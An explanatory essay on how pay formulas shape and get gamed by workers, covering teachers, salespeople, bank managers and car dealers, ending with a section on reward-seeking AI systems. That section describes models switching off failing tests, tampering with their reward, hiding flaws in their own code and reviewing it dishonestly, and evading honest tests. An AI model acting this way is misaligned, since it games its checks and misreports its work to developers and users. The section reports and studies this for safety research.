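*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) had the comparison group that Misra and Nair lacked. It studied village schools in Rajasthan run by the charity Seva Mandir. Each school had one teacher and closed when that teacher was absent, which happened 44 per cent of the time. In September 2003 the charity gave cameras to the teachers of 57 randomly chosen schools. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. The day counted if the photographs were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children.

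In rupees, a teacher's monthly pay in these schools was

500 + 50 × max(0, days − 10).

In the camera schools, a teacher who came on ten days or fewer earned 500 rupees, and one who came on 20 days earned 1,000. Teachers in 56 comparison schools received 1,000 rupees however often they came. Over 30 months, teachers were absent 21 per cent of the time in the camera schools and 42 per cent in the comparison schools.

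The flat part of the formula should make attendance depend on the date. Suppose a teacher has come on nine days, and that staying at home is worth either 20 or 70 rupees to her each day, with equal probability. Once she has come on ten days, she will go in on the 20-rupee days and gain 30 rupees each time, so each remaining day is worth an average of 15 rupees to her. With three days left, including today, coming in today lets her earn extra on the other two, which is worth 30 rupees, so she comes in if staying at home is worth 20. With two days left, coming in is worth only 15 rupees, which is less than staying at home is worth on any day, so she stays at home. On the last day, coming in is worth nothing. She has a reason to come in again when the new month begins the next day.

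Teachers who had not passed ten days of attendance in a month were 19 percentage points more likely to attend on the first day of the next month than on the last day of that one. Teachers who had passed ten days were equally likely to attend on both. Illness would not explain the jump, because teachers who had been ill for most of a month would not be especially likely to recover on the first of the next. In the comparison schools, attendance did not vary with the day of the month.

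Teachers could still game the cameras by going home between the two photographs. Duflo and colleagues had photographs and an unannounced visit for 1,337 school days, and the visitor found the teacher missing between two valid photographs on only 54 of them. When a visitor arrived, teachers were as likely to be teaching as those in comparison schools, so the attendance bonus did not seem to reduce their work in class. After a year, pupils in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests than those in comparison schools.

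### Good fits and bad forecasts

Duflo and colleagues then modelled the teacher's daily choice. Each day she compares the value to her of staying at home with what another day's attendance would add to her pay, now or later in the month. They estimated several versions of the model from the camera schools' records and used each to make two forecasts. The first was how often teachers would come if there were no bonus, which the researchers could check against the comparison schools. The second was how often teachers would come under a rule that Seva Mandir introduced in December 2006, which paid 700 rupees for up to 12 days and 70 rupees for each further day.

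The table gives days attended per month in four of the eight versions.

| Assumption about teachers | Original bonus | No bonus | New rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All value staying at home equally | 17.2 | 1.3 | 21.5 |
| Each has a fixed value of her own | 17.3 | 7.0 | 20.0 |
| Two types, and a reason to stay at home can last for days | 16.8 | 12.9 | 17.8 |
| Values vary, and one absence makes another more likely | 18.4 | 9.8 | 20.2 |
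| Actual attendance | 17.2 | 12.9 | 17.4 |

The simplest version fits the original bonus best but makes the worst forecasts. It assumes that every teacher would rather stay at home and comes in mainly for the money, so it predicts that hardly anyone would come without a bonus. But teachers on a flat wage came on about 13 days a month. Some probably liked teaching, did not want to disappoint parents or feared a scolding from the charity. This version also overestimates the effect of money, predicting that a 10 per cent higher bonus would raise attendance by 11 per cent, whereas Duflo and colleagues' preferred versions put the increase at 2 to 3 per cent. A researcher who had only the camera schools' average attendance could not have seen the mistake.

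The version with two types of teacher forecast both situations well. The researchers had estimated it from the first five days of each month, so its figure for the original bonus was partly a forecast too. The new rule turned out to be an easy test, because average attendance rose only from 17.16 days to 17.39. A prediction of no change would have been wrong by about 0.2 of a day, while the two-type version was wrong by 0.4. The other three preferred versions were wrong by between 1.9 and 2.8 days. Only one of those three did clearly better than the version in the second row of the table, which Duflo and colleagues do not prefer and which was wrong by 2.6 days.

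Forecasting attendance without a bonus was harder, because it differed by more than four days from attendance with one. The two-type version got it exactly right, but the researchers already had the comparison schools' figures when they chose their preferred versions, so this success partly reflects selection. Seva Mandir changed the rule after the researchers had estimated their model and written the first draft, so the test against the new rule was a real forecast for the versions in that draft. An anonymous referee suggested the approach in the fourth row, so the researchers probably estimated that version after they knew the outcome.

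Duflo and colleagues also used the model to recommend paying a bonus of 75 rupees for each day worked beyond the 21st in a month. They calculated that the charity would get the same 17 days a month for 22 per cent less money. Most teachers would be on the flat part of this formula for most of the month, and the saving depends on their working towards a bonus that many would never reach. They warn that such simulations become less reliable the further a rule is from those the teachers have faced.

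### From bonuses to commissions

Kishore and colleagues persuaded a drug company in an emerging economy to replace its bonuses with commissions. They had monthly sales data from 458 territories for the 18 months before the switch in October 2008 and the 18 months after. The old plan paid everyone in a territory a lump sum for reaching a quarterly quota, while the new one paid them 8.33 per cent of sales above a lower quota.

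The researchers set the commission to pay the same as the bonus at the old quota. If that quota was 100, the bonus was 2.5 and the commission was 8.33 per cent of sales above 70, which also came to 2.5 at 100. A team that sold 90 earned nothing extra under the bonus and 1.7 under the commission. A team that sold 120 earned 2.5 under the bonus and 4.2 under the commission.

The comparison suggests that weak teams that had no hope of reaching 100 should work harder because 70 may be within reach, and that strong teams should too because they no longer have a reason to stop at 100. Kishore and colleagues' model predicts gains in both groups, with the largest among weaker teams, and an uncertain effect in the middle. They estimate that sales per person rose by about 24 per cent overall, with gains of about 42 per cent near the bottom of the range and 15 to 20 per cent near the top.

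The overall estimate of a 24 per cent gain is less certain than the pattern. Every territory switched to the new plan in October 2008, in a national drug market that had been growing by more than 10 per cent a year, so adjusting for the calendar can't fully separate the plan's effect from market growth. Without adjustments, quarterly sales per person rose by 10 per cent, while some versions of the analysis give a gain above 50 per cent. An increase is plausible, but 24 per cent is not a precise measure of the commission's effect.

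To study timing shifts, the researchers sorted territories by how much of their quota they had sold two months into the quarter. The table shows their estimates converted to percentage differences from a territory's usual sales.

| Share of quota sold after two months | Bonus: last month | Bonus: next month | Commission: last month | Commission: next month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | −34 | +36 | +32 | +5 |
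| Two thirds to all | +16 | +3 | +10 | 0 |
| One third to two thirds | +5 | −11 | +5 | 0 |
| Less than a third | −27 | +18 | −17 | +8 |

Under the bonus, teams that had already met the quota or had little hope of meeting it sold much less in the last month of the bonus period and much more in the month after. Jensen and Oyer had described both reasons for delay years earlier, so theory had predicted this result. A team might naturally slow down after two exceptionally good months, but that would not explain why its sales then rose above their usual level.

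Kishore and colleagues predicted that, under the commission, teams that had met the quota would pull orders forward, because they could not be sure of earning commission in the next quarter. Those teams' sales did rise in the last month of the quarter. But if they had taken the orders from the following month, sales in that month should have fallen, and instead they were slightly higher than usual. The researchers describe the evidence for their predictions here as weak, but this one seems to have failed. The teams seem to have worked harder instead of moving orders.

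Kishore and colleagues also explain why they found timing shifts although Steenburgh did not. The office-equipment orders in Steenburgh's study were large and required long negotiations, while pharmacies placed many small orders. The drug company's salespeople could also offer better credit terms and, within limits, lower prices.

### The visits that earned no pay

The drug company wanted its salespeople to visit doctors as well as pharmacies. A pharmacy visit could produce an order at once, while a doctor visit might lead to more prescriptions later. But pharmacists could legally substitute another brand, so the company could not trace a sale to a doctor visit. It required a minimum of about 7.5 doctor visits a day and paid nothing for extra visits.

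After the switch, doctor visits fell from 10.1 to 7.9 a day and pharmacy visits rose from 4.9 to 6.7. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask theory predicts this change when an employer pays more for measured work. Under the bonus, salespeople who reached the quota during a quarter made about 8 doctor visits a day before reaching it and 13 afterwards; under the commission, the figures were 8.5 and 6.9. Sales beyond the quota earned no further bonus, so salespeople on the bonus plan then had time for work that paid nothing. Salespeople reported these visits themselves, though managers checked some of them at random, so the exact numbers may be unreliable.

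The loss of doctor visits also makes the sales gain harder to judge. If doctors gradually prescribed fewer of the company's drugs, some of the lost sales would have come after the 18 months in the study. For this reason, Kishore and colleagues advise caution about removing ceilings on pay where salespeople have valuable unpaid duties. A ceiling discouraged useful selling at the lens maker, while the drug company's bonus worked as a ceiling and left salespeople time to visit doctors. The effects differed because of what else salespeople could usefully do, which isn't part of either pay formula.

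Kishore and colleagues say they built their model to organise their findings. Its more specific claims, such as that salespeople return to unpaid tasks after meeting a quota, are therefore partly explanations of results the researchers already had. Their findings on delayed orders and the general neglect of unpaid tasks are better tests, because other researchers had published those predictions long before the company changed its pay plan.

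### What the forecasts needed besides the contract

Theory could predict the direction of several changes without any data on the drug company's staff. Misra and Nair, and Duflo and colleagues, needed long records of the same people under an earlier formula to predict how large a change would be. Because the old formulas had thresholds, salespeople and teachers had strong incentives on some days and weak ones on others, so the researchers could see how much they responded to money. The records of a company that had always paid a flat commission would not have contained this variation in incentives.

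The records mattered because people differed so much. Daljord and colleagues estimated that the cost of effort, d, ranged from 0.005 to 0.101 among 58 of the lens maker's salespeople. In their model, effort under a straight commission is inversely proportional to d, so the same commission would draw about 20 times as much effort from the salesperson with the lowest d as from the one with the highest, if the two were otherwise identical. Duflo and colleagues likewise got their best forecasts after allowing for a small group of teachers who strongly preferred to stay at home.

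Patience is harder to estimate, so researchers often have to assume a value for it. Duflo and colleagues assume that a teacher cares as much about money at the end of the month as about money today. This is reasonable over a few weeks, but the ratchet example shows how much a similar assumption could matter over several quarters. *The Comprehensive Effects of Sales Force Management*, a later study of sales staff, allows for present bias (the tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards) and compares its model's predictions with the results of a field trial.

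A forecast must also account for whether the employer will apply the new formula as written. Duflo and colleagues studied a scheme in which the government of Rajasthan monitored nurses with time and date stamps and threatened to halve the pay of those who were absent half the time. Absence fell by about half while the government carried out the threat. After a few months, officials began to excuse large numbers of absences, and the nurses were soon absent as often as those outside the scheme.

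Finally, the researchers had to know what people could do. In their models, the lens salesperson can only choose how hard to work, and the teacher can only come in or stay at home. These short lists were adequate because salespeople did not set prices and teachers could do little to tamper with a sealed camera. A similar model of executives with share options would have left out backdating until a researcher thought to include it, however much data there was on executives' patience or dislike of risk.

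## What the pay formula leaves undetermined

A sales manager often earns a bonus if her team's combined sales for the year reach a quota. Judging by the research on salespeople, she is likely to push for early orders and discounts. She can also raise this year's sales through decisions about her staff, which her pay formula does not cover.

### Weak salespeople in the last quarter

Suppose one member of the team is experienced but sells little. A replacement would probably sell more in the long run, but would typically need six to twelve months to learn the job and find customers. Dismissing the weak salesperson late in the year therefore lowers that year's sales. The lost sales do not affect the manager's bonus if the team will finish well above or below the quota, but if the team needs his sales to reach the quota, she has a reason to keep him until the year ends.

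Benson looked for this pattern at 244 firms that used the same online service to calculate sales pay. The records covered 7,492 managers and 61,092 subordinates. He classed salespeople as poor performers if they ranked in the bottom quarter after adjusting for job and experience. He then estimated whether the manager needed each one's sales to reach her annual quota.

In the last quarter, poor performers whose sales the manager needed to reach her quota left at a rate of 5.6 per cent a month. The rate was 18.6 per cent when she was going to miss the quota even with their sales and 22.2 per cent when she was going to reach it without them. The team's overall performance cannot explain the lower rate, because successful and unsuccessful teams both lost more of their poor performers than teams near the quota did. In the first month of the next year, the poor performers whose sales had been needed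 were the most likely to leave.

These raw rates probably exaggerate the effect. Someone who sells more is more likely to make the difference between missing and reaching the quota, and is also less likely to lose his job for other reasons. After allowing for each salesperson's progress towards his own quota, Benson estimates that overall last-quarter turnover among poor performers was 15 per cent lower than it would have been if managers had not needed some of them. About a fifth of the missing departures took place early in the next year, and the rest did not happen.

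Managers also lowered their subordinates' quotas. Firms let them do this for salespeople who have had bad luck, because someone with no hope of a bonus may stop trying. A manager close to her own quota can use the same power to get more sales before the year ends. Benson attributes 13 per cent of the reductions in the tenth and eleventh months to this motive. He found no similar increase in reductions in the twelfth month, when a lower quota would have had little time to affect sales.

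Benson predicted both patterns before testing them, but he had learned what managers could decide by interviewing people in the trade, and could not have learned it from the bonus formula alone. Firms had a good reason to give managers this power, since a manager can often tell whether poor results come from lack of ability or bad luck, and head office usually cannot.

Managers can also game their pay in ways that an outsider would struggle to list. Ethical Systems' *Middle Meddling* describes a company where managers' pay depended on whether their staff met sales goals that managers and staff both knew were unreachable. When the company refused to lower the goals, managers devised ways for their staff to cheat its internal systems. The researcher who discovered this had come to study a new IT system.

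### Protection against unknown actions

An employer who cannot list everything an employee might do can still limit her losses from the unlisted actions. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, considers an employer who knows some of the employee's possible actions, suspects there are others, and has no idea how likely they are. The employer judges a contract by the worst average result it could give her. Carroll proves that the best contract by this standard pays the employee a fixed share of output.

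For example, suppose honest work is equally likely to produce $1,000 or $2,000, and the effort is as bad for the employee as losing $100. The employer considers paying him either a third of output or a $500 bonus whenever output reaches $1,000. If he works honestly, both plans on average pay him $500 and leave the employer $1,000.

Suppose he knows a shortcut that produces exactly $1,000 without any effort. Under the bonus plan, it earns him the same $500 and saves him the effort, so he takes it and the employer keeps only $500. Under the one-third share, the shortcut would pay him $333, which is less than the $400 that honest work is worth to him after accounting for his effort, so he works honestly.

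This protection holds even if the employer does not know about the shortcut. The employee can always do honest work, which is worth $400 to him on a one-third share, so he will take another action only if it is worth at least that much. His average pay must then be at least $400, and because she keeps $2 for every $1 she pays him, she keeps at least $800 on average. With a share α, she is guaranteed (1 − α)/α times what the employee can gain from the actions she knows about.

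The bonus plan guarantees the employer much less. Suppose an action that takes no effort produces $1,000 slightly more than 80% of the time and nothing otherwise. The employee can expect to earn slightly more than $400 from it, so he takes it, and the employer keeps only about $400 on average.

If the employer pays a smaller share, she keeps more for each dollar she pays, but honest work is worth less to the employee. In this example, the best share is about 26 per cent, which guarantees her about $825, the most any single contract can guarantee.

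Carroll assumes that the employee's pay can't fall below zero, that both parties care only about average amounts and not risk, and that the employee knows all his options and picks the best one for himself. The most important assumption is that pay depends on the output the employer actually wants. The guarantee would therefore not cover an executive who puts a false date on a share option, because he raises his pay without producing anything. It would also not help a school whose teacher neglects an untested skill.

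Even where the assumptions hold, the employer can't predict what the employee will do. He may work honestly or take any other action worth at least $400 to him, and she knows only the most that his choice can cost her.

### Learning to exploit a bonus

People may also need time to discover what a pay plan rewards. In *Ability, Adverse Learning and Agency Costs*, Frank and Obloj (2009) followed the branch managers of a Polish retail bank for 13 months after the bank introduced a new plan. Each branch had a monthly target for the total value of its loans to new customers. Once a branch passed 80 per cent of its target, the manager earned a bonus for each new loan, at a rate that rose in steps until the branch reached 130 per cent. Managers could set the interest rate on some loans and influence how much customers borrowed.

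The manager's target was based on the amount of money lent, but her bonus was based on the number of loans, so the best loan size for her changed during the month. Below 80 per cent of the target, she needed large loans to reach the threshold. Above 130 per cent, a loan of 500 zloty earned her the same bonus as one of 2,000 and would probably raise her future targets by less. She could also split a large loan among members of the same household, which managers called "slicing".

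Managers made more small loans as they approached and passed the target. They also offered lower interest rates when they were behind. Customers wanted more loans in the last week of the month, which should have let the bank keep its rates up, but managers lowered them.

Frank and Obloj estimated how demand varied with the interest rate and calculated that the bank had made 12 per cent less profit than it would have at the rates that maximised immediate profit. That estimate is probably too high, because the bank was expanding and may have wanted cheap loans to attract customers. Counting only the discounts in the last week of the month, which the bank had discouraged, gives a loss of 3 per cent. On either measure, the loss grew by about four percentage points over the 13 months, although the plan had not changed.

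Obloj and Sengul (2012), in *Incentive Life-cycles*, studied the same kind of loans over 13 months at a Polish commercial bank, probably the same one. Loan revenue and employees' bonuses both rose. The share of revenue the bank kept rose at first, levelled off and then fell steadily. Obloj and Sengul attribute this to employees learning how to sell more and to exploit the plan.

If the bank had judged the plan by its first few months, it would have overestimated its later value. However, Frank and Obloj could not compare the trend with what would have happened without the plan, because all the branches they studied had the same one. They adjusted for changes in demand, but some of the growing loss may still have had other causes, such as tougher competition.

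### Why loopholes come back

Employers also change a contract when they see employees exploiting it. Jehiel and Newman (2009), in *Loopholes*, give the example of Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer that put counters on its typewriters and paid typists by the keystroke. One typist ate lunch at her desk with one hand and hit the most convenient key as fast as she could with the other. The company went back to fixed wages and close supervision.

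Jehiel and Newman suggest that employers keep making mistakes of this kind because a contract that prevents cheating also prevents other employers from seeing that cheating is possible. In their model, each new employer sees how another employer's worker behaves before choosing a contract, but doesn't see that worker's contract.

Suppose a simple contract earns an employer 100 if cheating is impossible and nothing if it is possible. A protected contract, which includes costly monitoring, earns 60 in either case. She should choose the simple contract if she puts the chance that cheating is impossible above 60 per cent. Before observing anyone, she puts it at 50 per cent.

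Suppose that cheating is in fact possible and that half of existing employers use each contract. Half of the new employers will see someone cheat and choose the protected contract. The others will see honest work, but they know that monitoring could have caused it, so their estimate of the probability that cheating is impossible rises only to 0.5/0.75, or 67 per cent. That is high enough for them to choose the simple contract, and their employees cheat. The next group of employers will again divide equally, so the loophole survives even though every new employer who sees cheating chooses the protected contract.

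Observing more employees reduces the problem but does not end it. If each new employer watched ten employees, about one in six employers would still choose the simple contract.

The same beliefs and costs can also lead to a different result. If every employer starts with a protected contract, nobody sees cheating or learns whether it is possible. Employers' estimates stay at 50 per cent, and they all keep paying for protection even if they don't need it. Someone who knew everything about the work and the employers' initial beliefs therefore could not predict which contracts they would use, let alone how their employees would behave.

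The model relies on employers knowing little about each other's contracts. If they could read them, a costly rule against cheating would suggest that someone had seen that kind of cheating. Jehiel and Newman reply that an outsider may not know what a rule is for. A company might forbid employees to gather in the coffee room because they waste time there, or because the ceiling contains asbestos. This is plausible, but Jehiel and Newman offer only a theory with some examples and do not measure how often loopholes return. *Loopholes in Complex Contracts* supports the general idea with a simulation in which terms are copied from old contracts into new ones, as lawyers usually do.

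### Paying car dealers in advance

People can also respond differently to the same payment depending on when they receive it. An American car manufacturer paid dealers a bonus for reaching monthly sales targets. It had learned from behavioural economics that people often work harder to avoid losing money than to gain the same amount, so it wanted to pay the bonuses in advance and take them back from dealers who missed their targets.

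Pierce and colleagues persuaded the manufacturer to test the idea first. The test involved 294 dealerships and $66m in bonuses (Miller, 2024, *Research reveals claw-back bonus schemes can lead to big losses*). The researchers randomly assigned 140 dealerships to receive bonuses in advance, while the others received them afterwards as usual. A dealer who reached a target ended the month with the same bonus under either arrangement.

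Paying in advance reduced sales by an estimated 5 per cent and cost more than $45m in revenue over four months. The drop in sales probably came from the threat of losing the money, since having it early should not have hurt a dealer's business.

The researchers' explanation depends on the dealers having two targets. The manufacturer had divided its models into two groups, one with a large bonus and one with a small bonus. Sales in the small-bonus group fell, while sales in the large-bonus group hardly changed. Pierce and colleagues argue that dealers neglected the small-bonus models to avoid losing the larger bonus.

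Suppose a dealer could earn a $40,000 bonus on the first group and a $10,000 bonus on the second. Moving a salesperson to the first group would raise the chance of the larger bonus by 10 percentage points and lower the chance of the smaller one by 30. It would also cost the dealer $1,500 in ordinary profit because fewer cars would be sold. On average, the dealer would gain $4,000 from the larger bonus but lose $3,000 from the smaller one and the $1,500 in profit, so the dealer would not move the salesperson.

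Now suppose the dealer already has both bonuses and feels each dollar taken back as if it were two. Moving the salesperson then reduces the expected pain of losing the larger bonus by the equivalent of $8,000 and increases the expected pain of losing the smaller one by $6,000. With ordinary profit still counted once, the dealer comes out ahead by the equivalent of $500, so the dealer moves the salesperson and total sales fall.

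If dealers were shifting effort in this way, one might expect sales in the large-bonus group to rise, and the researchers detected no increase. But general discouragement would not explain why sales fell only in the other group. The pattern also reversed once a dealer was certain to lose the large bonus, which fits with dealers choosing between the two groups.

The manufacturer had good reason to expect that dealers would care more about a bonus they might lose, but it had not worked out what they would give up to keep it. The labels on the Chinese clothing stores' pay slips may likewise have affected effort without changing anyone's pay.

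### Different people under the same plan

Managers at the Polish bank had the same bonus plan but gamed it to different degrees. Their monthly targets depended partly on past sales, so a good month could raise later targets. The bank kept the exact rule secret. Frank and Obloj asked managers to predict their next targets and classed those with smaller-than-average errors as having high "plan knowledge".

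These managers cost the bank about two percentage points more of its profit than the others did. They offered lower interest rates on average, and once they had passed 130 per cent of the target, the share of small loans was 6.3 percentage points higher. Their branches also had more bad loans. Having a master's degree made no difference, so the bank could not have identified the more expensive managers from their education.

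It is less clear that understanding the plan caused the gaming. The researchers measured plan knowledge after the 13 months, under a later bonus plan. Steering their sales carefully towards each target may have taught managers how the bank set targets.

A target that rises with past sales discourages patient people most, as at the contact-lens maker, but only if they have noticed the rule. In Frank and Obloj's simple model, the bank pays a manager a bonus of b for each unit above the target and raises her next target by a fraction λ of any excess. A manager who has not noticed the rule responds to the full bonus, while one who has noticed responds as if it were b/(1 + λ/r), where r is the monthly interest rate she would require to wait for her money.

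If b is 60 zloty and λ is 0.1, an impatient manager who needs 30 per cent interest acts as if the bonus were 45 zloty, while a more patient manager who needs 10 per cent acts as if it were 30. A colleague who hasn't noticed the rule responds to the full 60, so the three will work at different rates under the same plan.

Some people also pass up chances to cheat. Frank and Obloj cite a study by Nagin and colleagues (2002) of telephone fundraisers who could exaggerate the donations people had promised. When their employer checked fewer reports, many still did not cheat, and how they felt the employer treated them partly explained who did and who didn't. Others may not have noticed that checks had become less frequent. An employer who sees no cheating can't easily tell whether workers are honest or haven't noticed the opportunity, though honesty is likely to last longer.

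Colleagues can influence each other too, as in the New York schools where departments' marking habits lasted only while the same teachers stayed. The amount of gaming may therefore differ between two branches with the same contract and similar staff, depending on who worked there before.

### What the remedies cost

Paying a fixed share of sales removes the reason to move an order across a deadline. It would also stop the staffing decisions that Benson found, because in his model a manager who has no quota bonus and receives even a tiny share of the gains replaces weak salespeople as soon as she identifies them.

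Yet the firms Benson studied rarely used flat commissions, which pay even for sales that need little effort, such as some renewals by existing customers. The people who designed the firms' pay plans told him that quotas avoid some of this cost and show employees what level of sales they need to keep their jobs. As a compromise, a firm can keep the quota but drop the lump sum and hold the commission rate constant around the quota, which weakens the incentive to game.

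Adding measures can protect work that a single measure would miss. But if each measure has its own target and bonus, employees may sacrifice one for another, as the car dealers apparently did. The Polish bank's plan used both the value and the number of loans, and managers exploited the difference between them. Comparing salespeople with one another removes the effect of luck they all share, but gives them less reason to help colleagues.

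A firm can also correct a particular distortion. For example, it could lower a manager's quota whenever she hires someone new, so that replacing a weak salesperson would not endanger her bonus. Benson points out that this would also give her less reason to hold on to good salespeople.

Keeping part of the formula secret makes it harder to game. Suppose a salesperson will receive $5,000 for reaching a quota of 100 sales. If she knows the quota, the hundredth sale earns her $5,000 and no other sale earns anything by itself. If she knows only that the quota is equally likely to be anywhere from 90 to 110, each sale in that range raises her expected pay by about $250. She no longer has a special reason to stop at 100, or to bring forward an order that would take her from 99 to 100.

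Ederer, Holden and Meyer's scheme also relies on uncertainty. The employer picks one of two pay formulas at random after the work is done. If each formula paid for only one task, an employee who knew which task would count would spend all his time on it.

If a coin toss will decide which task is paid, an employee's choice depends on how he feels about risk. One who cares only about average pay still spends all ten hours on task A. One whose satisfaction rises with the square root of his pay spends about 6.7 hours on A and 3.3 on B. He will earn either $133 or $33, which averages $83 but is worth only $75 to him because of the risk. The employer therefore pays, on average, about $8 more than the uncertain pay is worth to him. A colleague who is equally cautious but faster at task B will divide the hours the other way round.

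The coin toss reduced gaming by the cautious employees, but it also made their behaviour harder to predict. An outsider who knew the announced formula could have predicted that everyone would neglect the unpaid task. To predict behaviour under the coin toss, the outsider also needs to know how fast each person works at each task and how much they dislike risk.

Carroll's result does not rule out randomising either. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, shows that the principal can usually improve her guarantee by choosing at random among several fixed shares. This helps only if she believes that randomising protects her against the worst case, which it would not do if the agent's hidden options could depend on which share she drew.

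Quotas are often uncertain without firms intending it, because the rules for crediting sales are complicated and some customers cancel. But Benson reports that designers generally avoid plans that employees cannot understand, because such plans can damage morale and weaken the incentive to work.

A secret rule may also lose its effect as employees learn it. At the Polish bank, 85 per cent of managers disagreed that the bank told them how it set their targets, yet some could predict the targets well. Secrecy may have helped the bank at first, since managers who did not realise that good sales raised their targets had no reason to hold back. But managers who had worked out more of the rule cost the bank more. An outsider with a copy of the bonus plan would not have known the rule.

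## Reward-seeking AI systems and the comparison with paid agents

AI developers also shape behaviour with a formula. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a score called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that tests the model's code. An episode is a set of actions that share a reward, such as all the steps of one attempt at a programming problem.

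A reward-seeker is an AI system that chooses its actions by what it believes its grader rewards. It differs from a system that has only a narrow trick that happened to score well in training. For example, a model might learn to switch off any test that its code fails. If an engineer then reads the code instead of running tests, a model with only this trick will keep switching off tests even though this no longer earns reward. A reward-seeker that knows about the change will stop, and will write code that looks good to an engineer. A reward-seeker may never cheat, because when the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, it behaves just like a model whose goal is to help.

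### Why a reward-seeker might be predictable

If an AI system seeks only a high reward on the current episode, anyone who knows the reward rule should be able to predict its behavior, much as one can predict from a quota when a salesperson will hurry a deal. Its misconduct should also show early, because it gains nothing by waiting for a better opportunity.

Alex Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers*, published by Redwood Research in January 2026, argues for early detection. A teacher who thinks of changing answer sheets has to weigh the gain against the years of salary she could lose. A developer who catches a reward-seeking system can retrain or withdraw it, but only after the episode, when the system no longer has anything at stake. The system should therefore take a higher reward whenever it can.

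Mallen describes experiments called honest tests, in which developers put an AI system in an isolated container, truthfully offer it full control of its own training, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. If an ordinary task would give it a reward of 0.7 and tampering would give it 1, a pure reward-seeker will tamper, even if it knows that the developers will then refuse to use it.

The test works only if the system believes the offer. The system might suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train it to behave differently. Mallen suggests developers could build a reputation for honesty. He also expects other warning signs, such as clumsy attempts to seize the reward during ordinary training. These would show that something was wrong with the system's motives, but not necessarily that it was a reward-seeker.

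### A motive that developers could satisfy

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, from April 2026, proposes deliberately giving a model this kind of motive. Before reinforcement learning, developers would teach the model to want a high score on the current task. If flawed grading then rewards cheating, training should strengthen this fairly harmless wish instead of a more dangerous one, such as a wish for long-term power. The name refers to a dam's spillway, which safely carries off excess water.

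Once the model is working for users, the developers would promise it the maximum score whatever it does. Suppose it can't write a program that passes its tests, but can run a command that ends the program early and makes the tests appear to pass. In training, it might use the command to get the maximum score. With that score guaranteed, cheating would not raise its score, and it can report the failure to the user. Redwood compares the motive to hunger, which stops driving behaviour once a person has eaten.

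An executive whose bonus has reached its ceiling is in a similar position, except that she can save profit for next year's bonus, while a model that cares only about the current task has no reason to save anything. The drug company's salespeople are a closer parallel, because they made more unpaid visits to doctors once they had met their quota. They presumably had other reasons to make those visits, and the spillway plan also works only if the model still has other, helpful motives.

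Redwood Research is unsure that promising a model full marks would stop it from gaming its score. Wanting a high score is enough to earn the maximum reward, so this motive might crowd out the others during training. A model guaranteed full marks might also stop thinking hard or trying again after a failure. The promise would do nothing about narrow tricks that the model uses out of habit, since these don't depend on wanting a score.

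Experiments with a capped reward give another reason for caution. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes agents that earned reward for relieving an internal need, up to a fixed limit. In both tasks, the agents relieved the need and ended the episode without solving the task, although solving it was the best strategy at every setting tested. A modest penalty for resetting the signal got them to do the task again. A language model that understands a promise of full marks might react differently, but anyone who predicted these agents' behaviour by working out the best strategy from the reward rule would have been wrong.

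### Four doubts about the prediction

Mallen doubts that anyone can predict what a reward-seeker will do when nobody rewards it, as is often the case once it is working for users. If it saw a 1 per cent chance that it was still in training, one kind of reward-seeker would act as though that were certain and try to please an imagined grader. Another kind would give the reward only 1 per cent of its usual weight and follow its other motives. The two could behave identically throughout training. Similarly, Duflo and colleagues' simplest model of teachers fitted attendance under the bonus but predicted it badly without one.

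In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Redwood Research, May 2026), Mallen adds that a system in this position might start to reflect on its goals, with unpredictable results. It could arrive at a long-term goal that played no part in its training.

The length of an episode is also uncertain. Suppose a model can earn 1 by hiding a flaw in its code, and its next job is to review the same code. An honest review earns 0.5 but cancels the reward for the code, and a dishonest review earns nothing. If the model treats both jobs as one episode, it hides the flaw, because that earns 1 instead of 0.5. If it treats them as separate episodes, the reward for the code no longer matters during the review, and it reports the flaw. An outsider who knows both rewards but not what the model treats as one episode can't predict what it will do. Mallen worries more that a system might treat all its work as one episode,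 which would give it time for far more ambitious ways of securing its reward.

Outsiders might also offer rewards. Redwood Research considers a hostile country, or an AI system that has seized power, promising to reward a model later for helping it against the developers. Redwood calls it "worryingly likely" that such distant offers would influence reward-seekers. This is speculation, but if developers can easily satisfy a motive, others can too, and knowing the developers' reward rule would not reveal what others had offered.

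Some similar motives are much harder to detect. An influence-seeker, in Mallen's terms, wants to keep shaping what the AI does and will give up reward to do so. It would turn down the offer in an honest test because accepting might lead developers to withdraw the AI.

Testing could therefore leave developers with the systems that are hardest to detect. Imagine 100 candidate systems, of which 60 are reward-seekers, 20 are influence-seekers and 20 have the motives the developers want. An honest test exposes 54 of the reward-seekers but misses six that don't believe the offer. Of the 46 systems that pass, 26 still have unwanted motives. The share with unwanted motives has fallen from 80 to 57 per cent, but the share of influence-seekers has risen from 20 to 43 per cent. If developers train systems against the test instead of discarding the ones that fail, they may also teach reward-seekers to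 distrust the offer.

### Two copies of one model

OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published a direct measurement of reward-seeking in July 2026. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too. A belief here is information that the model acts on.

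Researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that took a false claim for granted. They chose this over putting the claim in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test. When they used a prompt to set a grader's wishes against a user's, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in one case treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code to suit the user.

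The first claims concerned harmless points of style in the programming language Python. For example, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension. One copy of the model learned from documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learned from documents with these preferences reversed. If the documents had described only the grader's preference, the model might have used comprehensions because it inferred that users liked them too. Giving the grader and users opposite preferences rules out that explanation.

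A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the formula for the result:

grader gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f).

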